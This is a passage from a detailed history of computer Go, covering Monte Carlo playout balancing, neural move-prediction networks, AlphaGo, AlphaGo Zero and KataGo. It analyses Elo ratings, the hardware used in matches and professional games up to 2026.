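The learned policy was the stronger player, but inside the search it was no better than random moves. It was also far slower, at 150 playouts a second, so it would have done even worse with equal time. Gelly and Silver tested the playouts directly on 200 positions with known results. The learned policy's evaluations were never nearly as accurate as MoGo's, although it remained the stronger player in games started from those positions.

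The same policy plays both colours in a playout, so the average result can still be right if both sides make mistakes of similar size. Mistakes that favour one side bias the average. If a policy defends weak groups well but rarely finds the move that kills them, almost every playout will let a dead group live. Running more playouts doesn't remove this error, because it is the same each time.

### Simulation balancing

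Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, turned this explanation into a training method. They call a policy strong if its individual moves lose little, and balanced if the losses of the two sides cancel out on average. The quantity to minimise is

imbalance = average over positions of (average playout result − true value)²

They illustrate the difference with an artificial game of 100 moves that starts level. In one version, Black loses 0.1 points per move on average and White loses 0.2. Each side makes 50 moves, so the average playout ends 5 points in Black's favour. In another, both players are much weaker and lose 0.5 points per move, but their errors cancel, so the average playout correctly ends level.

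To train a policy, the program takes a position and estimates its true value with a deep search. It then runs a batch of playouts and compares their average result with that value. If Black wins too rarely, the policy needs to change in Black's favour. A separate batch shows how, by measuring which patterns were more common in the playouts that Black won. The program adjusts each pattern's weight by

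step size × (true value − average result) × effect of the weight on Black's result

Silver and Tesauro tried this on tiny boards, with 107 weights for patterns of at most 2×2 points. They compared it with a policy trained to imitate good moves and one trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy according to whether it wins. The search was very simple: it ran 100 playouts after each legal move and had no tree. These are the ratings on the 6×6 board:

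| Playout policy | Elo playing alone | Elo in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0 | 970 |
| Trained to imitate good moves | 569 | 1047 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning to win | 850 | 1023 |
| Trained for balance | 658 | 1301 |
| Hand-written policy from Fuego | 374 | 785 |

The policy trained to win was almost 200 points stronger than the balanced one when playing alone, but almost 280 points weaker when used in the search. Silver and Tesauro describe their best program as comparable to GNU Go, which is fair on the 5×5 board, but GNU Go was 233 points ahead on 6×6. Fuego's hand-written patterns, which resembled MoGo's, did worse than random moves, so patterns that work on one board size may fail on another.

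It was not clear that simulation balancing would help a serious program. An attempt to repeat the result on the 9×9 board had failed, possibly because of programming errors. In 2010, Huang, Coulom and Lin tested the method in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice*, using Huang's program Erica, which already used Coulom's learned patterns. Erica analysed 5,000 positions from its own games with 100,000 playouts each, and the results served as the positions' true values. On the 9×9 board, balancing raised Erica's win rate against Fuego from 69 to 78 percent, or about 80 Elo points. Huang and his colleagues tried many settings and reported one of the best, so the reported gain may be slightly too high, but most settings gave between 73 and 78 percent.

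Some of the balanced weights favor moves that a Go teacher would consider bad. One pattern ranked 1,847th of 2,051 when Erica learned from expert games, and 11th after balancing. Huang and colleagues suspect that such moves help playouts settle whether a group is alive. In one case, a bad move inside a dead group's eye space may provoke the killing reply that random play often misses. Balancing also made Erica much more likely to save threatened stones immediately. Experts sometimes play a threat elsewhere first, but that tactic is too subtle for a playout.

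On the full board, balancing lost its advantage. The program won 33 percent of its games against GNU Go with weights balanced on the 9×9 board, and 42 percent with weights learned from expert games. Huang and his colleagues removed most of the difference by increasing the weight for playing near the last move, but balancing still gave no gain. By then Zen and Crazy Stone both learned from expert moves, and progress on the full board did not depend on solving the balance problem.

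### Zen and Crazy Stone against strong players

Zen, written by Yoji Ojima, became the leading program on KGS. Grace found that it had improved by close to one dan a year since 2009. According to the forum discussion *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, in August 2010 Zen became the first program to hold a 3 dan rank consistently, and it reached 5 dan less than a year later. In March 2012, yoyoma reported in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* that one Zen account had reached 6 dan and that another, which ran on slower hardware and played slower games, was 5 dan.

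That same month, Zen played two games against Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan professional famous for building large frameworks in the centre. It won by 11 points with five handicap stones and by 20 points with four. According to the British Go Association, Takemiya said he "had no idea that computer go had come this far". American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012) attributed Zen's success partly to avoiding fights and relying on its evaluation of the whole board. The article raised the question of whether programs could keep improving once smaller handicaps forced them to take more risks.

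The website computer-go.info lists no computer win against a professional on the full board with fewer than four handicap stones until AlphaGo's in October 2015. The British Go Association says that Zen beat a top professional with three stones in June 2013, but computer-go.info describes the opponent as 9 dan on Tygem, an internet server where amateurs can hold that rank. Zen won five of its six four-stone games against professionals in 2012, but only one of seven from 2013 to 2015. These counts leave out an event for which the list doesn't show who played whom.

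In 2014 Crazy Stone played a best-of-five match without a handicap against Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur who had won the German championship eleven times. It won the first game by 1.5 points and lost the next three. Zen played Dickhut in 2015 and also won the first game by 1.5 points and lost the next three. One win in four against a player of Dickhut's rating suggests a strength between 4 and 5 dan by the old European formula. The results gave no sign of progress over the year, but four games are too few to measure it.

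### When progress slowed, and what the hardware records show

*AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, by Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto in IEEE Spectrum, says that programs improved rapidly at first and more slowly "over the past few years". The KGS ranks suggest that the slowdown came in 2012, not 2008. Programs rose six ranks in under four years, from Crazy Stone's 2 kyu in November 2007 to Zen's 5 dan in mid-2011. That is more than one and a half ranks a year, compared with at most 0.8 for knowledge-based programs up to 1997.

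Hardware could explain part of this rise. For Zen, at least, computer-go.info gives the hardware used in several matches:

| Date | Zen's hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2010 | 8 cores at 2.26 GHz | Beat a 1-dan professional on 9×9, no handicap |
| November 2010 | 26 cores at 3 to 4 GHz | Beat a 4-dan professional with six stones |
| August 2011 | 26 cores | Beat a 6-dan professional with five stones |
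| March 2012 | 22 cores | Beat Takemiya with five stones, then four |
| November 2012 | 30 cores | Beat a 5-dan professional with four stones |

The most useful comparison is between November 2010 and March 2012. Zen's handicap fell from six stones to four, against a stronger opponent, while its hardware hardly changed. (The American Go E-Journal's description of the machines used against Takemiya adds up to 26 cores, not 22.) Newer processors do more work per cycle, and single games are weak evidence, but the KGS ranks rose over the same period. Most of that gain probably came from better programs. By contrast, the move from 8 cores to 26 earlier in 2010 gave Zen about five times the raw computing power, which by Coulom's figures for Crazy Stone could have been worth about 160 Elo points, or roughly one rank.

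The hardware records are much worse for the years before and after. Crazy Stone's rank in 2007 and Zen's first ranks on KGS are not tied to any fixed hardware, and computer-go.info lists no hardware for either match against Dickhut. If programmers moved to faster machines after 2012, the programs may have improved even less than the results suggest. If they kept their old machines, the stall shows only that changes to the programs had stopped improving results, and more computing power might still have helped.

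The handicap games may also exaggerate the stall. The list has only two games between 2012 and AlphaGo's first match in which a professional gave one of these programs three stones, and the program lost both. Professionals were also getting used to playing programs. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that people play one or two levels below their usual strength when they first meet a new program, because they use some of their moves to test it. Zen may therefore have looked a little too strong against Takemiya in 2012, and some of its later improvement may have been hidden because professionals were more familiar with it.

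## Neural networks that predict expert moves, 2008 to 2015

In December 2014, while Zen and Crazy Stone were making little visible progress, two groups independently showed that a neural network trained to predict strong players' moves could beat GNU Go without looking ahead. Clark and Storkey (2014) published *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* first. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), most of them at Google, published *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* later that month.

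### How a convolutional network reads a board

The input is a stack of 19×19 grids, called planes, each recording one fact about every point. Clark and Storkey used three planes for the stones of the player to move, one each for blocks with one, two, and three or more liberties. Three more planes described the opponent's stones in the same way. A seventh marked any point that the ko rule forbids, and an eighth distinguished the area beyond the edge of the board from empty points.

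A filter has a small grid of weights for each plane. The network centres the filter on every point in turn, multiplies each input by the weight over it, and adds up the results. Training sets the weights, but one could also design a 3×3 filter by hand to find captures. It would have a weight of 1 on each of the four neighbours of the centre in the plane for enemy blocks with one liberty, a weight of −4 at the centre of every plane that marks stones, and 0 everywhere else. The sum is positive only if the centre is empty and touches an enemy block with one liberty, which means the player can capture by playing there. The network replaces negative sums with zero, and the result is a new plane that marks captures.

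Each layer has many filters, and the planes they produce are the input to the next layer. Later layers can therefore combine simple facts into more complicated ones and cover more of the board. If the first layer has 5×5 filters and the rest have 3×3 filters, a value in the third layer depends on stones up to four points away, and a value in the twelfth layer depends on stones up to thirteen points away.

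Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere on the board, the network can recognize a shape it learned in one corner when it appears in another. Sharing weights also keeps the network small. A layer that turns 128 planes into 128 new ones with 3×3 filters has about 147,000 weights. With a separate weight for every pair of input and output values, it would have 2.1 billion.

The last layer gives each point a score z, which the network converts into a probability:

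P(move) = exp(z of the move) / sum of exp(z) over all points

A convolutional network that predicts expert moves gives each move a score z, then converts the scores to probabilities with Coulom's 2007 formula for patterns, using exp(z) as the move's strength. Coulom chose the features himself, whereas the network learns its features during training. At each training step, the program takes a small batch of positions and adjusts all the weights slightly to make the experts' moves more probable.

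### Four experiments

Sutskever and Nair had tried this six years earlier, in *Mimicking Go Experts with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2008). According to Clark and Storkey, these networks typically had fifteen 7×7 filters in the first layer and one 5×5 filter in the second. They predicted moves about as well as Coulom's patterns, but according to Maddison and colleagues this was not enough to play Go at any reasonable level.

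Tian and Zhu (2015) built the strongest of these networks for their program Darkforest, which they describe in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*. In the table, the results against Pachi, a free MCTS program, are from games with 100,000 playouts per move.

| Experiment | Training games | Layers | Moves predicted | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
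| Sutskever and Nair | Professional games | 2 | 34.6%, or 36.9% with several networks combined | Very weak | – |
| Clark and Storkey | 81,000 professional games | 8 | 41.1% | Won 87–91% against GNU Go, 14% against Fuego | Not tested |
| Clark and Storkey | 86,000 games from KGS | 8 | 44.4% | Won 85–86% against GNU Go, 12% against Fuego | Not tested |
| Maddison and colleagues | 160,000 games from KGS | 12 | 55.2% | Won 97% against GNU Go, 11% against Pachi | Won 87% against the same network without search |
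| Tian and Zhu | 145,000 games from KGS or 75,000 professional games | 12 | 57.1% | Won 100% against GNU Go, 73% against Pachi; 3 dan on KGS | 5 dan on KGS |

Clark and Storkey estimated their networks at 4 to 5 kyu. Maddison's lecture slides *AlphaGo and game-playing* (2021) reproduce a page that ranks Pachi at 2 dan on KGS with 100,000 playouts a move. By the old European formula, winning 11 percent of games against a 2 dan player suggests a strength of about 1 kyu. Darkforest's rank is better evidence because it comes from games against people.

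Tian and Zhu trained Darkforest to predict the next three moves instead of one, although it used only the first prediction when it played. This hardly changed how often the first prediction was right, but it raised the win rate against a weaker setting of Pachi by 10 to 15 percentage points. Their first version, which predicted one move, won 27 percent against Pachi's stronger setting. A second version, with three-move prediction, professional games and a few extra input planes, won 59 percent. Tuning the training better then raised this to 73 percent. Together, the two steps added about 340 Elo points without changing the network's depth or width.

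The KGS games came from players of mixed strength, although Maddison and colleagues call them professional in their abstract. To keep the network from imitating the weaker players, the group added nine input planes that gave the rank of the player to move. Against a fixed opponent, the network won 49 percent of games with this input set to 1 dan and 68 percent with it set to 9 dan.

Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to strength. A smaller network by Clark and Storkey predicted 36.8 percent of professional moves and beat GNU Go in about 70 percent of games. The smallest network that Maddison and colleagues tested predicted 37.5 percent of the moves in its KGS games but won 3.4 percent of its games against GNU Go. Professional games are harder to predict, but probably not by enough to explain this difference.

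Clark and Storkey had deliberately left out information about previous moves. Strong players often answer near the last stone, so a network can predict many moves by favouring that area, without learning much about which moves are good. When Sutskever and Nair removed this information, the accuracy of one of their networks fell from 34.6 to 21.8 percent. Maddison and colleagues' result against GNU Go shows that larger networks could use the information and still play well.

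### Why a network without look-ahead could beat GNU Go

According to Maddison, Ilya Sutskever, who worked on both the 2008 and the Google networks, pointed out that an expert can find a good set of moves in half a second, long enough for the brain to process the image of the board but too short for complex reasoning. By 2014 neural networks were nearly as good as people at recognising images, so they might also learn to find good moves in Go positions.

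The networks learned directly from millions of positions which moves strong players choose, whereas GNU Go relied on a long chain of rules in which one early mistake could spoil the rest. Even when the Google network missed the expert's move, its choice was often reasonable. The expert's move was among its top ten choices in 94 percent of positions, and Aja Huang, a 6-dan amateur and one of the paper's authors, predicted only about 52 percent of the experts' moves. Against an opponent that Clark and Storkey put at 6 to 8 kyu, consistently decent moves could make up for some serious mistakes.

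The result still surprised other programmers. Huang (2014) answered their questions in a mailing-list discussion named after the paper, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Erik van der Werf, whose own move predictor had lost consistently to GNU Go in 2003, found the paper so impressive that "it seems a bit suspicious".

Without search, the Google network won 47 percent of its games against Pachi, which ran 10,000 playouts a move and so visited about two million positions. Huang also tested the network against Fuego 1.1 running on two processor threads. The network won 56 percent of games when Fuego had five seconds a move and 33 percent when Fuego had ten. The network could not use extra time, so a search program could overtake it by searching for longer.

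The networks' worst mistakes came in positions that needed exact reading. Maddison and colleagues report that their network sometimes seemed to misjudge whether a large group was alive. Without search, Darkforest sometimes failed to make two eyes or lost a large group in a capturing race. It also occasionally lost stones in ladders, probably because ladders are rare in recorded games. Tian and Zhu therefore added a separate search for ladders.

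### Slow predictions and fast playouts

Combining a network with a search was the obvious remedy, but the network was far too slow to choose every move in a playout. DeepMind's later program AlphaGo took 3 milliseconds to choose a move with its policy network and 2 microseconds with its fast playout policy, according to a page of the AlphaGo paper that Maddison reproduces. At those speeds, a 200-move playout takes 0.6 seconds with the network and 0.4 milliseconds with the fast policy, which is 1,500 times as fast.

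The 2014 and 2015 programs therefore used their networks to guide the tree search and kept fast, pattern-based playouts. The network needs to evaluate each new position in the tree only once, however many playouts later pass through it.

Maddison and colleagues ran the search and the network in parallel. The search collected 128 new positions and sent them together to a graphics processor, a chip that performs many similar calculations at once, which returned the network's output 0.15 seconds later. In the meantime the search completed about 7,000 playouts without that output, and overall it ran about 55 playouts for every position the network evaluated. The combined program beat the network alone in 68 percent of games with 10,000 playouts a move, and in 87 percent with 100,000.

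Tian and Zhu made the search wait for the network before going deeper. This reduced the number of playouts, but it made the network's ranking available from the start at every position in the tree. With 1,000 playouts a move, their first network won 85 percent of games against the same network without playouts. The Google program gained nearly the same advantage from 100,000, although the networks and playouts differed too much for an exact comparison.

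The strongest version of Darkforest searched only the network's top three moves at each position for the first 140 moves, and the top five after that. Three moves at each position give 729 sequences of six moves, compared with 64 trillion for 200 moves at each position. The search could therefore look much further ahead, but it could not find a move the network ranked too low. Tian and Zhu report that the top moves sometimes left out the one that would save or kill a group, so the program remained weak in local fights. The network also overrated ko captures and handled positions with two kos poorly.

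Search raised Darkforest's KGS rank from 3 dan to 5 dan, but the version with search used 44 graphics processors to run 75,000 playouts in about 13 seconds a move. With 64 processors, Darkforest finished third in a KGS tournament in January 2016, behind the programs Zen and DolBaram. It would have won the event, but it lost a winning position against Zen because of an error in its time management. Zen had reached 5 dan in 2011 without a network of this kind, on far less hardware.

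Jin and Keutzer (2015) also put a network in the playouts, in *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go*. To make this fast enough, they used a small network with two layers and 16 filters, and ran 64 playouts at a time. UCB1 would have sent all 64 down the same path, because its scores change only when results arrive. Jin and Keutzer replaced it with Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each move from a distribution based on that move's results so far, then follows the move with the highest value. Because the draws differ between playouts, the playouts spread across different paths.

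Even so, one graphics processor completed only 80 to 170 playouts a second. At that rate, the 5,120 playouts the program used for each move would have taken 30 to 64 seconds. Tian and Zhu's pattern-based playouts ran at 16,000 a second on an ordinary 16-thread machine, fast enough to finish 5,120 in about a third of a second.

With these playouts and a twelve-layer network to guide the tree, the program's win rate against Pachi rose from 46 to 64 percent, a gain of about 130 Elo. Jin and Keutzer did not test pattern-based playouts in the same program, so they did not show that the slow playouts were worth the extra time. They also tried a three-layer playout network, which predicted expert moves more accurately but did slightly worse in the search. That difference could be due to chance, but Gelly and Silver had found the same problem with stronger playout policies in 2007.

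### Ideas, graphics processors and game collections

Researchers were applying neural networks to Go well before 2008. Maddison and colleagues trace convolutional networks for the game back to 1994, when Schraudolph and others trained one to predict territory. NeuroGo, from 1996, reached about 13 kyu on the full board with the help of alpha-beta search. Plaat recalls that most people considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games, and that students who tried them usually confirmed this.

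Large collections of games were also available before 2014. In 2006, Stern, Herbrich and Graepel learned patterns from 181,000 games, more than any of the later networks used. The deep networks needed many examples, but more games would probably have helped them little. A ten-layer version of the Google network predicted 55 percent of the moves it had trained on and 54.5 percent of new ones. The gap would have been much wider if the network had memorised its training games. Maddison and colleagues concluded that the network could still improve, and Clark and Storkey wrote that running time was their main limit.

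Size made an enormous difference. Maddison and colleagues played networks of several sizes against GNU Go:

| Layers | Filters per layer | Moves predicted | Win rate against GNU Go | Elo difference from GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% | −580 |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% | +80 |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% | +290 |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% | +500 |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% | +620 |

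The largest network was about 1,200 Elo points stronger than the smallest and needed about ninety times as much computation per position. Jin and Keutzer's two-layer playout network supports the same conclusion. They trained it in 2015 on more than 57,000 professional games, but it still predicted only 34.8 percent of moves, about the same as Sutskever and Nair's network in 2008.

More computation could replace some of the new ideas. Clark and Storkey forced their filters to be symmetrical, because a Go position is equivalent to its reflections and rotations. This added almost two percentage points to the accuracy of a small network, and meant they didn't have to train on all eight versions of every position. Maddison and colleagues instead trained on randomly reflected and rotated positions. In their tests, symmetrical filters improved a three-layer network by one percentage point but didn't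 help a larger six-layer one.

Graphics processors made networks of this size practical to train. Clark and Storkey trained theirs in four days on one card, while Tian and Zhu needed about two weeks on four cards. The Google group used 50 processors. In the mailing-list discussion, Hugh Perkins estimated that renting the computing power would have cost about $125 for Clark and Storkey's network and $2,025 for the Google one.

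These modest figures make it harder to blame the whole delay on hardware. Clark and Storkey's smaller network, which beat GNU Go in about 70 percent of games, took roughly a day to train. If graphics cards doubled in speed every two years, a card from 2008 would have needed about eight days. That would have been slow for researchers who had to try many designs, but feasible. In 2008 they also lacked a good reason to expect that a deeper network would succeed where a shallow one had failed. They got one in 2012, when a large, deep network far outperformed older methods at image recognition.

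## AlphaGo and its successors, 2015 to 2026

By late 2014 neural networks could suggest good moves, but Go programs still judged positions by playouts. DeepMind's AlphaGo added a second kind of network, which estimates who will win from a given position. This finally gave Go a usable static evaluation function, which chess programs had relied on from the start. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version that beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none in October 2015.

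### Two networks in one search

AlphaGo's policy network closely resembled the Google network of 2014. It had thirteen layers and predicted about 55 percent of strong players' moves. The bigger change was in how the search used these predictions. At each position in the tree, AlphaGo chose the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, T is the total number of tries for all moves in the position, and c is 5. The table compares this bonus with UCB1's (with its constant set to 1) for three moves in a position with 100 tries.

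| Move | P | Tries | AlphaGo's bonus | UCB1's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.20 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.17 | 1.52 |

UCB1 favours C because the search has hardly tried it, whereas AlphaGo gives C the smallest bonus because the network rates it as probably bad. But AlphaGo never rules C out, unlike Darkforest, which excluded moves outside its top few. If the search had still tried C only twice after 2,500 tries in total, C's bonus would have risen to 0.83. With this rule, AlphaGo did without progressive widening, and RAVE seemed to bring no further benefit.

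When the search reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position twice. The value network gave an estimate v, and a fast playout gave a result z. The program combined them as

value = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

with λ set to 0.5. If the network estimated 0.4 and the playout ended in a loss, the position scored −0.3. The policy network was too slow to run at every new position, so AlphaGo normally waited until a move had about 40 playouts before adding the next position to the tree.

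### Training computation

Silver and colleagues first trained the value network on recorded games from KGS, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They solved this by generating 30 million games of self-play and taking only one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones.

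A version of the policy network improved by reinforcement learning played these games. It beat the original network in more than 80 percent of games and, without any search, beat Pachi in 85 percent. Yet AlphaGo's search worked better with the weaker original. Gelly and Silver had a similar disappointment with stronger playout policies in 2007. Silver and colleagues suspect that human players consider a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

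Training the three networks took 50 graphics processors (GPUs) a total of 29 days, or about four years on one GPU. Lee and colleagues argued that other teams could not easily reproduce this. They estimated that a team with four GPUs would need a year to train the networks, and more than six years to generate the self-play positions.

The second figure looks about a hundred times too high, because it assumes 100 playouts for each position, whereas Silver and colleagues describe one game for each. At Lee and colleagues' speeds, playing one game for each position would take 24 days. A small team could therefore have repeated the training in a little over a year if it already knew which design would work. Finding that design required many more training runs.

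### What the components and the processors added

Silver and colleagues measured what AlphaGo's components contributed by switching them off. All versions had five seconds a move on a machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. Versions without the policy network used simpler learned patterns to guide the tree search.

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2890 |
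| Yes | No | Yes | 2416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1655 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1457 |

Starting from playouts alone, adding the policy network raised the rating by 959 points, and then adding the value network raised it by another 474. In the opposite order, the value network added 620 points and the policy network 813. Playouts were still important, since removing them from the full program lowered its rating by 713 points, though that figure may be too high. In direct games, the version without the value network beat the version without playouts 61 percent of the time. That win rate implies a gap of about 80 points, but their ratings differ by 239.

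The version with playouts alone is a poor baseline for progress, because it was weaker than existing programs. Crazy Stone was rated 1929 and Zen 1888. AlphaGo's playouts contained less Go knowledge than theirs. Its real lead over the best earlier program was therefore 961 points, or about four ranks at the 230 points a rank that Silver and colleagues use. Handicap games support this estimate: AlphaGo won 77 percent of its games against Crazy Stone after giving it four stones. (White kept the komi in these games, so the handicap was slightly smaller than usual.)

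A second test varied the hardware. Its games allowed only two seconds a move, so comparisons within this table are more reliable than comparisons with the table above.

| GPUs | CPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 |
| 4 | 48 | 2850 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 |
| 112 | 764 | 3079 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 |

The 176-GPU configuration of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui had more than twenty times the hardware of the single-machine version but was only 250 Elo points stronger. That gain was about half of what the value network added, and it works out to about 55 points per doubling of hardware. At that rate, matching the value network's contribution would have taken almost nine doublings of the single machine's hardware.

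Extra hardware mattered much more when AlphaGo had few GPUs. A second GPU added 557 Elo points, probably because one GPU could not run both networks fast enough to keep up with the search. Even with one GPU, AlphaGo was rated about 250 points above Crazy Stone, which used 32 CPUs.

A more accurate network could also weaken the program if it was too slow. Silver and colleagues raised the policy network's prediction accuracy from 55.4 to 57.0 percent by widening it and averaging its output over all eight reflections and rotations of the board. This network won 69 percent of games against the standard one when neither used search. When used in AlphaGo's search, it won 5 percent, because each prediction took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

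These tests separate the effects of software from those of the hardware used in play, but they don't isolate the effects of the hardware used in training. The value network's 474-point gain came from an idea that also needed 30 million games of self-play and a week of training on 50 GPUs before the first match.

### Earlier forecasts

In March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In 1997, soon after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut had told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat people at Go. When *Wired* asked Coulom in 2014, he guessed about ten years, and Plaat recalls that specialists generally expected it to take at least that long.

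Hut's forecast was too pessimistic even by the trend of the time. HandTalk's best results in 1997 suggest a strength of about 6 kyu, some fourteen ranks below a 9-dan professional. Knowledge-based programs had been gaining 0.6 to 0.8 ranks a year, and at that rate they would have caught up between 2015 and 2021. This projection is accurate partly by luck, since actual progress came in bursts with slow years between them.

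Coulom had better evidence. Programs needed a handicap of about four stones against top professionals, so his guess implied that they would gain a little over a third of a rank a year. That was reasonable given how slowly they had improved since 2012, but he could not account for the effect of deep networks, which beat GNU Go later the same year. Doshay's 2008 forecast, by contrast, had been too optimistic.

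### AlphaGo Zero removes the human games and the playouts

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was rated about 600 points above the one that beat Fan Hui. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the later version had larger networks, a value network trained on AlphaGo's own games, and 48 TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks. Nobody has published how much each change contributed.

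The same paper introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. It replaced the two networks with one that gives both move probabilities and an estimate of the winner. The search kept almost the same selection formula but no longer ran playouts. Each trip down the tree ended with one evaluation by the network.

The network started with random weights and learned from games that the program played against itself, with 1,600 evaluations for each move. While the program kept playing, training repeatedly adjusted the network on positions drawn at random from the most recent 500,000 games, to reduce

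(z − v)² − Σ π × log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. z is the game's result and v is the network's estimate of it, so the first term corrects the evaluation. In the second term, p is the probability the network gave to a move, π is the share of the search that went to that move, and the sum covers all moves. If the network gave a move 10 percent but the search spent 60 percent of its effort there, training raises the network's probability towards 60 percent. The next search then starts from better suggestions and can improve on them again.

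After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. It played on 4 TPUs against its opponent's 48, so faster playing hardware cannot explain the result. Better network design explains part of it. Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same self-play games and found that a residual network, in which blocks of layers adjust their input instead of replacing it, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

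DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero through self-play and also trained a network of the same design on human games. The second network predicted human moves better, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day.

Computation had partly moved from play to training. AlphaGo Zero used a twelfth as many chips as its predecessor to play, but its self-play training needed about 260 times as many network evaluations as the original AlphaGo's. At about 200 moves per game, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games needed about 1.6 trillion evaluations. The 30 million games used to train the original AlphaGo's value network needed only about 6 billion, because the program chose each move without search.

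### KataGo makes training cheaper

Later programs reduced this computation without giving up self-play. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2020) compares Wu's free program KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of DeepMind's method. ELF trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo became stronger than ELF's final version after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same model, or 1.4 GPU-years. The final networks were also the same size, so the fiftyfold reduction in computation is unusually clear evidence of better software.

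Several changes contributed to the saving. One was to get more training information from each game. A game takes hundreds of searches to play but provides only one win or loss for training the evaluation, so KataGo also learned to predict the final score and which player would own each point. If it misjudges one corner, comparing its ownership predictions with the final board shows where the mistake was, which the win or loss alone does not.

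KataGo also searched most moves quickly. Early in training, it used 600 evaluations on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225, so it could play 2.7 times as many games with the same computation as it could using 600 on every turn. It learned moves only from the full searches, because a small search rarely departs far enough from the network's own choice to be useful for training. This left a third fewer positions for learning moves, a small loss compared with the gain in game results.

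Some of Wu's other improvements, such as adding extra information to the input, used knowledge of Go. Like the earlier program Darkforest, KataGo learned to predict the opponent's reply as well as the next move.

### Do programs still need the tree?

After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's final network had an Elo rating of 3055 without search, nearly as strong as the 176-GPU version that had beaten Fan Hui. Search added 2,130 points, bringing the rating to 5185. If the program ran at the same speed as in training, it could make about 20,000 evaluations in its five seconds a move, so each doubling of the number of evaluations added about 150 points on average. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports a gain of about 200 points from doubling the search, even with its final network.

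The search has also continued to improve. KataGo's developer, lightvector, credits version 1.9.0 with a gain of about 75 Elo points from better search with the same network (*KataGo 1.9.0 released!*). A later version, according to KataGo's *Releases*, merges identical positions that arise from different orders of moves, so the tree becomes a graph and the program searches each position only once. This avoids some of the work that earlier programs repeated, but it doesn't help when a threat elsewhere has changed the rest of the board.

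Better networks can also reduce the search needed to reach a given strength. In 2026 KataGo added transformer-based networks, which can combine information from distant parts of the board within a single layer. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports significantly stronger analysis with the same number of evaluations and almost the same speed. AI Sensei sells this analysis and gives no ratings, so its notice shows that the networks were practical but not how much strength they added.

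### Programs and people in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap in each game. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), few people in the Go world had expected him to win, because KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. Shin avoided fights and protected his initial lead of about 18 points.

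The conditions favoured him. He had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), could not calculate during his turns. KataGo reportedly ran on four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards from 2020, but the source, DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, is a machine-written brief. Two wins in three games are also compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 9 to 99 percent.

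Even so, the match suggests that ratings from games between programs exaggerate the gap between programs and people. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, which would equal a handicap of more than six stones at 230 points a stone. KataGo is probably at least as strong as AlphaGo Zero, yet Shin was competitive against it with a two-stone handicap. One reason is that a stone is worth more Elo points between very strong players. Professionals have also spent ten years learning from these programs.

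KataGo's networks were still improving in May 2026 with computing time donated by volunteers, according to its release notes. Superhuman programs have had blind spots that far weaker opponents could exploit, and defences remain incomplete. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that adding transformer layers cut one attacking program's success rate from 70 to 24 percent.

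## What faster hardware added, and what a 2006 program would have done in 1993

On large machines, each doubling of AlphaGo's hardware added about 55 Elo points. Earlier MCTS programs gained more per doubling, at least with the numbers of playouts they normally used. Programmers measured the gain in these earlier programs by giving one version twice as many playouts per move as another, which has the same effect as running it on a processor twice as fast.

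### What a doubling was worth

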